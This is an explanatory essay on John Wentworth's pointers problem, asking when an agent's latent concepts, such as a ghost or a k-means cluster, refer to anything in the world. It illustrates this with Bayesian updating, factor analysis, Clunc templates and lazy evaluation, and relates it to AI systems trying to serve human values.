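# Whether a learned agent's internal concepts refer to anything in the world

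## What it means to ask whether a concept refers

An agent that learns about its surroundings, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, builds an internal model of them, and most of what that model contains is nothing the agent ever senses directly. A person's model contains trees and may also contain ghosts. The concept of a tree seems to stand for a pattern that turns up in many places on Earth, while the concept of a ghost probably stands for nothing. Philosophers call what a word or thought stands for its referent, and they have long argued over what it takes to have one. *The Pointers Problem* (2020) uses the examples of trees and ghosts. It is an essay by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want.

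Wentworth observes that the concepts of a tree and a ghost feel alike from the inside. To the person thinking about it, each seems to be a real thing in the world that one could learn more about, rather than a variable in a model. In programming, a pointer is a piece of data that holds the address of other data, and there may be nothing at that address. Wentworth borrowed the term from Abram Demski, who with Scott Garrabrant had written in *Embedded Agency* (2019) of "stable pointers to value", meaning indirect references to what people value. Wentworth widened it to cover anything in a model that seems to stand for something outside the model.

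### Observables, latents and concepts

Wentworth poses the problem for an idealised agent, a textbook reasoner who stands in for a human. Its world model is a probability distribution over a large number of variables, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, arranged in a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, never in a loop. For every variable the agent stores the probability of each value given the values of its direct causes. The product of these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

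$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \text{direct causes of } X_i)$$

A few of the variables are observables, meaning the agent senses their values directly. For a human, these are something like the photons hitting the retina and the vibrations in the ear. Nearly all the rest are latent variables, or latents, whose values the agent can only infer. Trees, rocks, cars and other people are latents, and so are the atoms that make them up.

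Take the tree. In the graph an arrow runs from "there is a tree ahead" to "brown and green light reaches the eye". The agent senses the light and reasons back up the arrow by Bayes' rule. Suppose that before looking it gave the tree a probability of 0.5, and that it expects such light with probability 0.9 if a tree is there and 0.1 if not. After looking, its probability for the tree is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

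Now suppose the same agent is in an old house at night, and its model has an arrow from "there is a ghost in the attic" to "the stairs creak". It starts at 0.1 for the ghost and expects a creak with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.2 if there isn't. When the stairs creak, its probability for the ghost rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The procedure is the same as before, and the agent doesn't have to establish in either case that the world contains anything of the kind the latent describes. A ghost latent can therefore enter the model, gain support from evidence and affect what the agent does, just as a tree latent can.

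*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to Wentworth's later work with David Lorell, uses a ball to address why even a tree in plain view might be classed among the things nobody senses. When a toddler looks at a ball, her brain constructs "this ball" from a stream of visual and perhaps tactile data, leaving out almost everything about the ball's atoms. Her concept of balls in general is even further from her senses. It is a set of expectations, for instance that balls are roughly round and that they bounce or roll when they land, and she can reuse it for every new ball she meets.

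A concept is a latent, or a reusable template for latents of one kind, that the agent uses to predict or decide. Its referent is the thing, property or pattern in the world that it stands for. A concept with no referent is called empty.

Referents need not be objects. The temperature of a gas, an example Wentworth and Lorell often use, is a property of a vast number of particles taken together, and a person who reads it off a thermometer senses only the light coming from the scale. A person can also have an empty concept without holding a false belief. Wentworth's other example of an empty concept is the perpetual motion machine, a device that would run forever with no supply of energy. An engineer can understand the idea, use it to explain what is wrong with an inventor's drawings, and be sure that no such machine could exist.

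In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell point out that an agent's observables take their values from its sensors and its chosen actions go out through its motors, so these variables have a fixed tie to the world that latents lack. They imagine an agent that believes it lives in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and that wants as many "gliders" (small patterns that travel across the grid) as possible. The agent is then connected to a light sensor and a motor in an office. It will be confused and predict badly, but it breaks no rule of Bayesian reasoning, even though its gliders correspond to nothing in the office.

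That agent would fail at almost everything, but most people who believe in ghosts do not. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39 percent of US adults said they believe in ghosts or spirits of the dead, according to Religion Unplugged's *Don't Believe Boo* (2025). Gallup describes Americans' paranormal beliefs as largely unchanged since its 2001 survey. These figures are not evidence about whether ghosts exist. But if Wentworth is right that they don't, an empty concept can persist for decades in many otherwise useful models.

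### Wentworth's two questions

Wentworth asks when a latent corresponds to something in the world, and what it corresponds to. Let $w$ be the complete state of the environment, down to the physics. For a latent $L$, the question is whether $L$ stands for some function $g(w)$ and, if so, which one. The temperature of an ideal gas has a good candidate, since it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the particles. For "there is a tree ahead", $g$ would take the arrangement of matter in front of the agent and return yes or no, though borderline cases such as shrubs would be unclear. Nobody has a candidate for the happiness of ghosts.

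The notation makes the problem look easier than it is. One can write down endlessly many functions of the world's state for any latent, but we still need a rule that picks out one of them as the thing $L$ stands for, or rules them all out. Wentworth leaves "correspond" undefined and counts defining it as part of the problem.

He also allows the counterpart to be in a second agent's model. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by the same writer as the ball example, describes a human and a robot looking at the same tree. It asks whether each of them picks the tree out as a thing, and whether they would be talking about the same thing if they discussed it. The essay proposes the beginnings of a rule, which is that a concept "binds to" reality when there is a reliable and consistent mapping between the two. The sign of such a mapping is that the agent gets solid predictive power from the concept.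 This is a natural proposal, but it relies heavily on prediction, and the agent in the old house may predict creaks tolerably well.

### Why it matters whether ghosts can be happy

Wentworth came to the question of whether concepts refer by thinking about values. His agent picks actions to maximise expected utility, where the utility $u$ is a number that measures how good things are according to the agent. This raises the question of what $u$ takes as its input.

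Most people's wishes are about the world rather than about observables. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who wants their spouse to be happy. If the wish were about observables, a spouse who hid their misery well enough would satisfy it completely. Wentworth's later review of his own essay adds a case that doesn't involve another person's feelings. Some people pay to have their names etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, they have lost what they paid for, even though they will probably never find out.

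The complete physical state of the world is also the wrong input to $u$. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they care about trees and other people, hardly ever molecules. So the inputs must be latents, the high-level things in the agent's own model, and $u$ must take their true values rather than the agent's estimates. This raises no obvious difficulty for a spouse. But suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts, $H$. She can always calculate her expected utility $E[u(H)]$, because the expectation is over the probabilities in her own model. However, $u(H)$ has no actual value, because there is no $H$ in the world.

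Wentworth goes further and calls any talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input. That seems too strong for wishes about trees and spouses. His own essay treats the error as a problem to be solved, since the phrase makes sense again once we say what the latents point to.

The problem becomes practical when an AI system with a better model of the world than its user tries to help that user. The system has two options, and Wentworth likes neither. If it plans with the user's model, it inherits the user's mistakes. If it plans with its own, that model may not contain the latents the user cares about. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, imagines a person whose whole case for honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives rests on keeping the ancestors' ghosts content. This example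 weakens the objection that if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy and the helper has nothing to do. What a helper owes such a person is a separate question, but the simple instruction "make the world score well on this person's values" already fails when the concept those values depend on refers to nothing.

The worry is older than Wentworth's essay. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc described an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms, so its goal would be defined by something missing from the model. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay cited de Blanc and judged the question important but not that novel. That seems fair about the question, but Wentworth's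 diagnosis is different. De Blanc's agent gets into trouble when it changes its model, whereas on Wentworth's account any agent whose utility depends on latents has the problem, even if it never revises a belief.

### Emptiness and the conditions that resemble it

Wentworth lists four reasons an agent might not know the value of something it cares about, and they are easy to confuse. One is emptiness. In the other three, the function $g$ exists, but something prevents the agent from knowing its value.

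The agent may simply have the value wrong. In De Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four places when it has five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The number of places is a fact about the corridor, and the agent's belief about it is false. The agent could correct the belief by walking from one end to the other and counting its steps.

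In other cases, the data are insufficient. Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, because many arrangements of atoms produce the same video. In the notation above, two states $w$ and $w'$ give the agent identical observables although $g(w) \neq g(w')$. More video of the same kind won't help, but a different instrument might, up to a point. Similarly, the names either are or aren't on the plaque after the spacecraft has left, but no evidence of which will come back.

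An agent may also never consider a real quantity. Wentworth's example is the happiness of a random person in Mumbai whom he will never meet. This stranger is one of billions of referents of the template "person", and whether the stranger is happy today is as definite a fact as whether Wentworth is. Wentworth says he values the stranger's happiness, but he never estimates it, because nothing he does affects the stranger in a way he could predict. A mind of limited size works out a part of its model only when it needs that part to answer a question, which programmers call lazy evaluation.

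There is no $g$ for the happiness of ghosts, so the agent can't improve its estimate, because there is no true value to approach. New instruments or longer thought can't change that, though they may lead to a different kind of progress if the agent gives up the concept.

The agent gave "there is a ghost in the attic" a probability of 0.31, and there was no ghost. That estimate was merely wrong, provided the agent means something definite enough by "ghost" for the world to settle the matter. But a model that allows for a ghost also has latents for its mood, its memories and its reasons for being on the stairs, and if there is no ghost, none of these has a correct value. Similarly, because no perpetual motion machine exists, there is no correct value for how fast it turns. Wentworth's example suits this point because his imagined believer cares about the ghosts' happiness.

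An agent may be unable to tell a latent that refers to nothing from one that its data cannot determine. A woman might give a probability of 0.7 to her name being on a plaque and 0.7 to her grandmother's ghost being content. She might care about both equally and expect to learn nothing more about either for the rest of her life. Her name either is or isn't on the plaque, but there is no fact about the ghost's contentment for her to be right or wrong about. The two probabilities don't reflect this difference.

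## How abstraction can produce a concept with no referent

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth attributes concepts without referents to two features of a limited mind, abstraction and lazy evaluation. He makes the claim in one sentence and doesn't explain how either feature produces such concepts. Abstraction is the more puzzling explanation, because most of the concepts it produces clearly do refer to something.

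Abstraction replaces detailed information about something with a smaller summary. Mathematically, it is a many-to-one function $f$, which gives many different detailed states $w$ the same summary $f(w)$. Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI-risk podcast AXRP. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about $6 \times 10^{23}$), but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, three for each. A lid that opens adds a few more. Someone who knows only these numbers can still pick the bottle up and move it around.

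An agent smaller than its world has to lose some information about it. Suppose the agent's memory can be in $M$ different states and the world in $N$, with $N$ larger than $M$. Then at least two states of the world must leave the agent with the same memory. Wentworth gives the example of a human body, whose atoms can't record both their own states and the states of all the other atoms in the universe, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. The senses also lose information before it reaches memory, just as a video of a tree leaves out the positions of the tree's atoms.

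A concept can leave out detail and still refer to something. "Tree" ignores individual molecules, and countless arrangements of molecules count as one, but each of those arrangements really is a tree. Any summary $f(w)$ is by definition a function of the world's state, but the agent also takes it as a sign of something with further properties and forms expectations about those properties. If nothing in the world has them, the concept is empty even though the agent computed the summary correctly.

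### Dividing data that has no divisions

Clustering programs sort data into groups without being told what the groups are. *Data clustering* (Jain, 2009) describes the steps of k-means, one of the most popular methods. The user chooses the number of groups, $K$, and the program starts with $K$ provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres.

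For example, suppose a very large number of points, spread evenly from 0 to 1, are to be split into two groups. If the centres start at 0.1 and 0.4, the boundary between the groups is halfway between them, at 0.25. The means of the two groups, 0.125 and 0.625, become the new centres, which moves the boundary to 0.375. The next round moves it to 0.4375. With further rounds, the boundary approaches 0.5 and the centres approach 0.25 and 0.75.

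For points spread evenly over an interval of width $h$, the average squared distance from the middle is $h^2/12$. That gives 1/12 for the whole range and 1/48 for each half, so the share of the variance that the groups "explain" is

$$\frac{1/12 - 1/48}{1/12} = 0.75$$

The points are as dense at 0.5 as anywhere else, so nothing in the data marks a boundary there, despite the figure of 75 percent. The figure rises to 89 percent with three groups and 99 percent with ten. Jain notes that the error always falls as $K$ grows and reaches zero when every point has its own group. The boundary also depends on the range of the data. If the points ran from 0 to 1.2, the boundary would be at 0.6, and a point at 0.55 would change groups even though its value stayed the same.

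The university course notes *Introduction to Data Mining* (2018) warn that k-means always finds clusters, even where none exist, and advise checking them on new, independent data. Rerunning k-means on a new sample of evenly spread points won't help, because it will again put the boundary at about 0.5. A better check is to measure something k-means didn't use and see whether it changes sharply at 0.5.

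Compression gives another check. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* proposes that a statistical model binds to reality if it compresses the data well. Naming a point's group takes one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. For the evenly spread points, knowing the group halves the range of possible positions, which saves one bit when giving the exact position, so the net saving is zero. Now suppose the points lay only between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8, in equal numbers. K-means would put its centres in the same two places, but knowing the group would narrow the position to a tenth of the full range. That would save about 3.3 bits, for a net saving of about 2.3 bits over a code that treats every position from 0 to 1 alike.

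The label "low group" does refer to a definite property, being below 0.5, and someone who uses the label to round makes no mistake. The concept with no referent is that of two kinds of point, whose members share something beyond their position. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, separates these two uses. A researcher with a "constructive" aim divides the data for practical reasons, whether or not there is an essential difference between the groups. Someone with a "realist" aim wants to discover structure that is already there, as a biologist does when deciding where one species ends and another begins. The same program can serve both aims, so you can't tell from its output which kind of group it has found.

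A category can be real even when clustering fails to find it. Hennig's example is an attitude survey in which men and women give much the same answers. The distinction between the sexes is meaningful, but no method could recover it from those answers.

In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, brings up a more extreme division that philosophers discuss, in which random bits of Jupiter, Mars and Wentworth's hat make up a single object. All of the matter exists, and one could specify every atom in the object. But there is no reason to expect that examining the bit of Jupiter would reveal anything about the hat, and Wentworth agrees that the object is a bad abstraction.

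### Applying a template where nothing fits it

A concept that usually refers to something can fail to refer in a particular case. For example, a woman who grew up in a crowded house might have learned a template for a person as something that makes the boards creak, moves from room to room for reasons, and has moods. Whenever she heard creaking overhead, she filled in a copy of the template, and she was usually right. She now lives alone in an old house whose timbers contract as they cool at night. When she hears regular creaks overhead, she fills in another copy, which refers to no one.

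Her mistake depends on a many-to-one map. She summarizes both her brother's footsteps and the sounds of cooling wood as "regular creaks overhead." The two may differ in pitch and timing, but she doesn't keep those details. She didn't need them in the crowded house, but without them the summary is too coarse for the place where she now uses it.

Her template still refers to people, and only this copy of it refers to nothing. If Wentworth is right that there are no ghosts, neither the ghost template nor any copy of it refers to anything.

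More detail can correct this kind of error. A recording might show that the creaks lack the rhythm of footsteps, or a thermometer might show that they begin whenever the temperature drops. In the k-means example, by contrast, measuring the points more precisely would never reveal a boundary at 0.5.

She could also go upstairs and look. If she finds nobody, she can drop the idea that someone is there, or she can keep the idea but remove the visible body from it, perhaps borrowing features from her templates for other things. Searching the attic could refute the original idea, but the revised one is much harder to check, and the creaks will still seem to support it.

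### Treating a summary as a thing

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* gives intelligence as a typical first example of a latent in statistics. Nobody can measure it directly, but different attempts to rank people by it tend to agree. Researchers often study such agreement with factor analysis, a method that accounts for the correlations among many measurements by means of a few unobserved variables called factors. With a single factor $F$, the model for a person's score on test $i$ is

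$$X_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

Here the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ depends on the factor, and $e_i$ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the scores and the factor are standardized and the $e_i$ are independent of the factor and of each other, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$.

Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with comprehension and 0.48 with spelling, and comprehension correlates 0.42 with spelling. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor reproduce all three correlations exactly, and the analyst names the factor "verbal ability". The exact fit is weak evidence for the factor, because with three loadings to choose and three correlations to match, a solution exists for any three positive correlations of similar size.

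The statistician Brian Everitt complained in 1984 that investigators name their factors and then imply that these have "a reality of their own over and above the manifest variables", which are the variables actually measured. In his view, saying that verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common is only shorthand for the observation that scores on those tests correlate. Stern (2013) quotes the passage at length in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*.

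A theorem by Bruno de Finetti helps show how a latent can be only a summary of observations. *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (Farouni, 2017) presents it as a foundation for such models. If the order of an infinite series of observations doesn't affect their probability, one can always describe them as independent draws given some hidden quantity. For coin tosses, the hidden quantity is the long-run proportion of heads, which is a fact about the tosses. To say that something in the coin produces that proportion is a further claim.

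Test scores could also correlate without one ability causing them all. Perhaps children who read a lot learn more words, which makes reading easier, so they read even more and see more correct spellings. "Verbal ability" would then refer to something if it meant the overall pattern of scores, but not if it meant one inner quantity that causes them all. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) objects to the phrase "latent construct" because the phrase equates a concept with a quantitative variable. It recommends that researchers distinguish the concept, its underlying referent and the measurements.

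Everitt partly answers his own warning by allowing a scientist to use a factor as a working stand-in for something a theory describes, as long as she remembers that there is usually no empirical way to prove that the two correspond. Some stand-ins turn out to refer, including atoms, which a rule against believing in anything beyond the measurements would have excluded. Stern recalls that critics attacked Ludwig Boltzmann's account of heat because it relied on entities that nobody could observe directly. In 1905 Albert Einstein described mathematically how particles should jitter in a fluid, a visible effect that, according to Stern, only Boltzmann's kind of physics could explain.

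But scientists accepted atoms as real because of new evidence, and a factor needs new evidence too. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) argues that a good fit is no evidence about whether the factor causes anything. The paper treats factor analysis as a source of hypotheses and proposes testing the causal reading against a range of treatments and outcomes. In the model above, a teaching programme that acts only by raising $F$ should raise the three scores in the ratio 8 to 7 to 6. If it raises only the vocabulary score, it did not work through $F$. One such result might only mean that the teachers coached pupils for the vocabulary test. But if many different programmes raise the scores in other ratios, it becomes hard to maintain that a single ability lies behind them.

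*FactorFlow* (2026) presents a workspace in which language models help researchers interpret and name factors. It describes exploratory factor analysis as mainly a way to generate hypotheses. It also notes that researchers usually have more than one estimated model to interpret, and rival models can fit equally well. A convincing name for a factor is therefore no evidence that the factor refers to anything.

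### Chairs, monogamy and concepts that depend on interests

Many ordinary concepts look doubtful by these standards. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested adding "chair" to its examples and doubted that "chair" was a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools, office chairs and airplane seats vary widely in physical form. The reader proposed that they are united by being things one person can sit on, which seems a different kind of unity from that of dogs or an ideal gas.

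*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, an essay that pictures things as points in a space of their properties, notes that even a real cluster may have an exception to every simple definition one can invent. Unclear cases at the edges therefore don't show that the concept of a chair has no referent. A harder objection is that the concept depends on what people want to do with chairs. Still, "suitable for one person to sit on" is a function of the world's state, provided that the state includes human bodies as well as furniture. The concept also supports predictions. A person who has never seen a particular chair can expect it to hold an adult's weight and to have a seat at a convenient height. Whether it holds depends on the chair's condition, however much the person wants to sit down.

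*A Test Suite for Concepts* lists "monogamy" among concepts with a much less direct relationship to states of matter. A photograph of a couple could not show whether they are monogamous. The function $g$ would have to take in years of two people's behaviour, and perhaps their promises. It is also unclear which function $g$ is, since people disagree about whether one affair ends a monogamous marriage or whether a series of exclusive relationships counts as monogamy. Hennig discusses a similar case, the claim that the German Democratic Republic was a democracy, whose truth depends on which features of a political system one takes as essential. "Monogamy" thus seems to have several possible referents, and once a speaker settles on one, there is a fact about whether a given couple fits it.

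Wentworth suggests that if people get thoroughly confused whenever they try to use a word with each other, that is a sign the word has no natural abstraction behind it. Neither "marriage" nor "chair" causes much confusion. People argue about unusual marriages but mostly understand each other, and they can send a stranger to fetch a chair. But the test is weak evidence about reference, since people who share a tradition of ghost stories can also talk about ghosts without confusion.

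There is a serious case that a concept that depends on interests is empty. The world contains wood, metal and bodies, and on this view people add the line between chairs and everything else. If no one ever wanted to sit, nothing would make those objects a group. Hennig gives this view some support, though he does not call such concepts empty. He agrees with the philosopher Nelson Goodman that calling categories "natural" is unhelpful if it suggests that they have a special authority from matching a reality independent of observers. The k-means boundary adds to the worry because someone might find two groups useful, and if usefulness were enough for reference, almost any division would refer to something.

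The opposite view is that an agent's interests determine which questions it asks, but the answers depend on the world. Wentworth's whale example fits this view. He says it is more useful to group whales with fish when thinking about body shape, and with mammals for most of what biologists study, such as metabolism and genes. Both groupings track real similarities, which exist whatever the purpose. Hennig's position is also compatible with this view. He adopts the philosopher Hasok Chang's account of reality as whatever is not subject to one's will, and holds that reality limits the categories people can construct.

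The second answer is more convincing because it explains what is wrong with the k-means groups without implying that the concept of a chair has the same fault. The label "below 0.5" refers to a property of a point regardless of who finds it useful, but finding the groups useful doesn't make the points fall into two kinds. Similarly, people who want to sit can pick out a real relation between objects and bodies, but wanting company in an old house doesn't make it true that someone is in the attic.

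The first answer is right that agents with different interests may not share such concepts. This matters for natural latents, the concepts that Wentworth and Lorell expect very different minds to arrive at. An alien that never sits might have no concept of a chair. But if it studied human bodies, it could learn to tell which objects people can sit on and discover that it had misjudged one.

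## How lazy evaluation can produce a concept with no referent

Abstraction can leave an agent with an empty concept because it discards detail. Lazy evaluation, the other feature in Wentworth's explanation, can do so because it lets the agent's model contain far more than the agent has worked out, and some of those contents may correspond to nothing.

### Storing a rule in place of a world

*Embedded Agency* introduces an imaginary agent called Emmy, who is smaller than the environment she is part of and can't store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about it. She therefore can't use the textbook method of listing every possible state of the world and assigning each a probability.

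A causal graph takes far less space than a list of probabilities for every combination of its variables' values. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables, the list would have $2^{1000}$ entries, or about $10^{301}$. If no variable has more than three direct causes, the graph needs at most eight probabilities per variable, or at most 8,000 in total. But *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* points out that the graph still grows in proportion to the world it describes, so it is too big for an agent inside that world to store.

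Programmers solve a similar problem by storing a rule. No computer can hold a list of all the even numbers, but a program can store the rule "start at 0 and keep adding 2" in one line and use it to compute the five-hundredth even number, 998, when needed. Wentworth calls such a stored procedure a generator and suggests that people hold their world models in this form, expanding only the parts a question requires. This works only if the world has regularities, because a short rule can't describe a large world without them.

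A generator for a world model also has to handle uncertainty, which it can do by including random choices. *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review article on such models, gives the example of a program that rolls three dice. The program defines a probability for every possible sequence of rolls. If we fix the total at 13, 21 equally likely sequences remain. The second die is even in 12 of them, so the probability of this is 12/21, or about 0.57. An agent could similarly fix what it has sensed and use its generator to compute the probabilities of a latent's possible values.

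### Templates in Clunc

Wentworth invented a programming language called Clunc to show what a generator for a world model might look like. A program, also called a clunc, is a set of named fields with a rule for each. In one example, $x$ is 4, a field called "linear" is $2x + 3$, and a field called "result" is $x^2$ plus linear. Asking for the result gives 27.

The operator do() makes a copy of a clunc with one or more fields overridden. Setting $x$ to 2 makes the result in the copy 11. Setting "linear" to 0 instead makes the result 16, because $x$ is still 4. An override changes the fields that depend on the overridden field, but not the fields that the overridden field used to depend on. Interventions in a causal graph work the same way. For example, forcing a thermometer to read 30 degrees doesn't warm the room, though it may lead someone to open a window.

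Thomas Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* formally defines this operation for programs in general. The intervention adds a check before every instruction. If the instruction would change a variable being held fixed, the program continues as if it had made the change but leaves the value alone.

Cluncs can also contain copies of other cluncs. Wentworth uses this to model a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. He starts with a template for one logic gate, builds a second template from four copies of it, and combines the two into an 11-gate template for adding one column of digits. Thirty-two copies of that template make up the whole circuit, so a few short definitions describe 352 gates. He thinks of everyday objects in the same way. For example, a Corvette with a flat tyre is a copy of the car template with a couple of fields changed.

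A clunc can contain copies of itself. The factorial of a whole number $n$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and the factorial of 0 is defined as 1. Wentworth's template computes the result for $n$ as $n$ times the result for $n - 1$, or as 1 if $n$ is 0. This short template represents an infinite causal graph.

The copy for $n = 0$ still has a field for the result at $-1$. Computing that result would require the result at $-2$, then at $-3$, and so on forever, so the field has no value. Clunc never evaluates the field because the answer for 0 doesn't use it, so the template still gives the correct factorial of every whole number.

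### How a template can yield an empty concept

The following account of how lazy evaluation leaves some latents without counterparts in the world is a reconstruction based on Wentworth's description of Clunc.

An agent can make a well-formed query about something that doesn't exist. If its template for a person has a field for mood, the agent can query the mood of any copy of that template. To compute the answer, it needs only the rule for that field and the other fields the rule uses. It doesn't have to establish that the copy represents a real person.

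An agent can also easily copy a template and change it. It can take its template for a person, override the fields for being alive and having a body, and get the concept of a ghost. The ghost still has a mood, memories and reasons for being where it is, because the agent left those fields unchanged.

An agent benefits from being able to think about people who don't exist. Icard imagines an exam where students often forget their pencils. Everyone present has one, and someone claims that if five more students had come, they would have had pencils too. The idea of the five extra students refers to nobody, but the claim about them can still be right or wrong. It is right if the school always supplies enough pencils, and may be wrong if there just happened to be enough that day. An agent that could think only about people who exist couldn't consider the claim, and would also struggle to plan.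 An agent that can think about imaginary people goes wrong only if it loses track of which ones are imaginary and treats one as real.

Lazy evaluation can also hide a contradiction. Suppose an inventor has a template for a mill wheel that starts with 1,000 joules of stored energy and uses 50 joules per turn. Its speed depends on the energy it has left, so without a fresh supply it stops after 20 turns. The inventor overrides the speed with a constant ten turns a minute and calls the result a perpetual motion machine. He can calculate how much flour it would grind in a year and get a plausible number. The contradiction appears only if he calculates the energy left after 30 turns, which comes to minus 500 joules, an impossible amount. He got no warning when he overrode the speed, because the override removed the rule that tied the wheel's speed to its energy.

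### A human ancestor a million generations back

Suppose an agent stores this template for a human being, written in Clunc:

```
human = Clunc {
    species = "human"
    mother  = do(human)
}
```

Here do() has nothing to override, so it makes a fresh copy. In the agent's model, every human has a mother who is also human, but the agent creates a copy for the mother only when a question requires it. The agent expands one copy to answer a question about Ada's mother and two for her maternal grandmother. If it follows the same field back a million times, it reaches a copy whose species is "human", although no humans existed that long ago.

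There was no such human. A million generations span 25 million years at 25 years each, and 10 million even at 10 years each, but our species is only about 300,000 years old.

Ada did have an ancestor a million generations back, since her mother's line has no gaps, but it was a female primate of some other species. The phrase "Ada's ancestor a million generations back" refers to this animal, and the agent is only wrong about her species. But "the human woman a million generations back in Ada's line" refers to nobody. If the template also had a field for native language, the agent could guess the supposed woman's language as readily as Ada's grandmother's, but no guess could be correct.

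The rule fails only because it has no end, so ordinary questions wouldn't expose the fault. People rarely ask about more than five or six generations of a family, and the rule is right for about 12,000 generations of 25 years each.

Some modelling languages don't allow a rule like this. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for probability models in which the number of objects may be unknown. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a well-formed BLOG model can't contain a chain of dependence that goes back forever. The human template contains such a chain if Ada's eye colour depends on her mother's, her mother's on her grandmother's, and so on, because there is no first woman from whom the calculation could start. No general procedure can decide whether a model obeys this restriction, but some simple, easily checked conditions guarantee that it does.

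The agent could satisfy the restriction by adding a stopping point, as the factorial template does at 0. But a model that stopped at ten million generations would still contain the nonexistent woman, and one that stopped at 200 would leave out real people. A well-formed model defines a single probability distribution, but that distribution may be wrong about the past.

### Lazy utility

Wentworth extends lazy evaluation from beliefs to values. Suppose an agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for each thing it cares about, and it must choose between actions $a$ and $b$, which affect only $X_3$. Then

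$$u = \sum_i f(X_i), \qquad u(a) - u(b) = f(X_3 \text{ under } a) - f(X_3 \text{ under } b)$$

The other terms are the same under both actions and cancel, so the agent never has to calculate them. When the agent is uncertain, the same holds for expected utilities. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of someone choosing between lamb karahi and a sisig burrito for lunch. The choice doesn't affect his father's collection of old milk bottles, so he can ignore the bottles even though he cares about them.

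Suppose Ada cares about three things: her father's bottles, the contentment of her grandmother's ghost, and her lunch. She orders the same meal whether she puts the ghost's term at 50 or at minus 50. Someone who watched her order wouldn't learn what she thinks about the ghost, and she wouldn't learn anything about the ghost from the meal. An error about a variable that her choices don't affect never shows in her behaviour.

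This depends on what Ada thinks her choices affect. If she thinks the ghost minds her eating lamb, she has to estimate its reaction, and her belief may show in what she orders. Her enjoyment of lunch and the ghost's mood must also contribute separately to how much she values an outcome. If she could enjoy lunch only when the ghost was content, its mood would matter to every meal.

Lazy utility also makes it less of a problem to value something that doesn't exist. If there is no ghost, Ada's total utility has no actual value, but her comparison of two lunches doesn't use the term for the ghost. She can still choose well by her own standards, and a friend who doesn't believe in ghosts can help her do it.

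An agent may or may not have evaluated a latent, and the latent may or may not have a referent. All four combinations occur:

| | The latent has a referent | The latent has no referent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent has evaluated it** | The tree it is looking at | The mood of the ghost it thinks it hears |
| **The agent has not evaluated it** | The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai | The native language of a human ancestor a million generations back |

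An agent can move the ancestor's language from the bottom row to the top by thinking about it, but the ancestor will still not exist. The agent also cannot search all its unevaluated latents for ones with no referent, because listing them would require expanding the whole model.

### Models that allow for "none"

The human template does not allow a human without a human mother. Many modelling languages have a broader restriction of this kind. They assume a closed universe, in which every object has a name in the model and different names stand for different objects. *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives the example of a database that lists Bill as the father of William and of Junior. In a closed universe, Bill has exactly two children. In an open universe, he has at least one, since William and Junior could be the same person, and he could have any number of others, since the database may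 not list all his children.

A BLOG model contains "number statements", which give the probability of each possible number of objects of some kind. One small model in the article covers earthquakes, burglaries and alarms in up to three geological fault regions, each with zero to four houses. It allows 317,680,374 possible worlds, which differ in what exists as well as what happens. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) includes a model that draws a number of balls from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with a mean of 6. The probability of no balls is $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400.

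An agent with such a model can conclude that there are no ghosts in the attic. After one creak, the agent in the old house gave the ghost a probability of about 0.31. Under its model, a silent night is four times as likely without a ghost as with one. If the agent treats each night as independent evidence, five silent nights in a row lower the probability to about 1 in 2,300.

The ghost's mood needs different treatment because it has no correct value if there is no ghost. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, discuss a radar operator who sees identical blips from an unknown number of aircraft. Their model can include a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft, and this variable has the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. If the agent treats the ghost's mood the same way, it can keep the variable and still be almost sure that its value is "undefined".

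A small change of this kind also repairs the human template. Suppose each human has a 1 in 12,000 chance of having a mother who isn't human. This is a crude stand-in for a gradual change, since there was no definite first human. The probability that Ada's last ten maternal ancestors were all human is still above 99.9 percent. For a million generations it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{12{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-83}$$

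which is less than 1 in $10^{36}$. The agent can answer everyday questions almost exactly as before, without being committed to the impossible woman.

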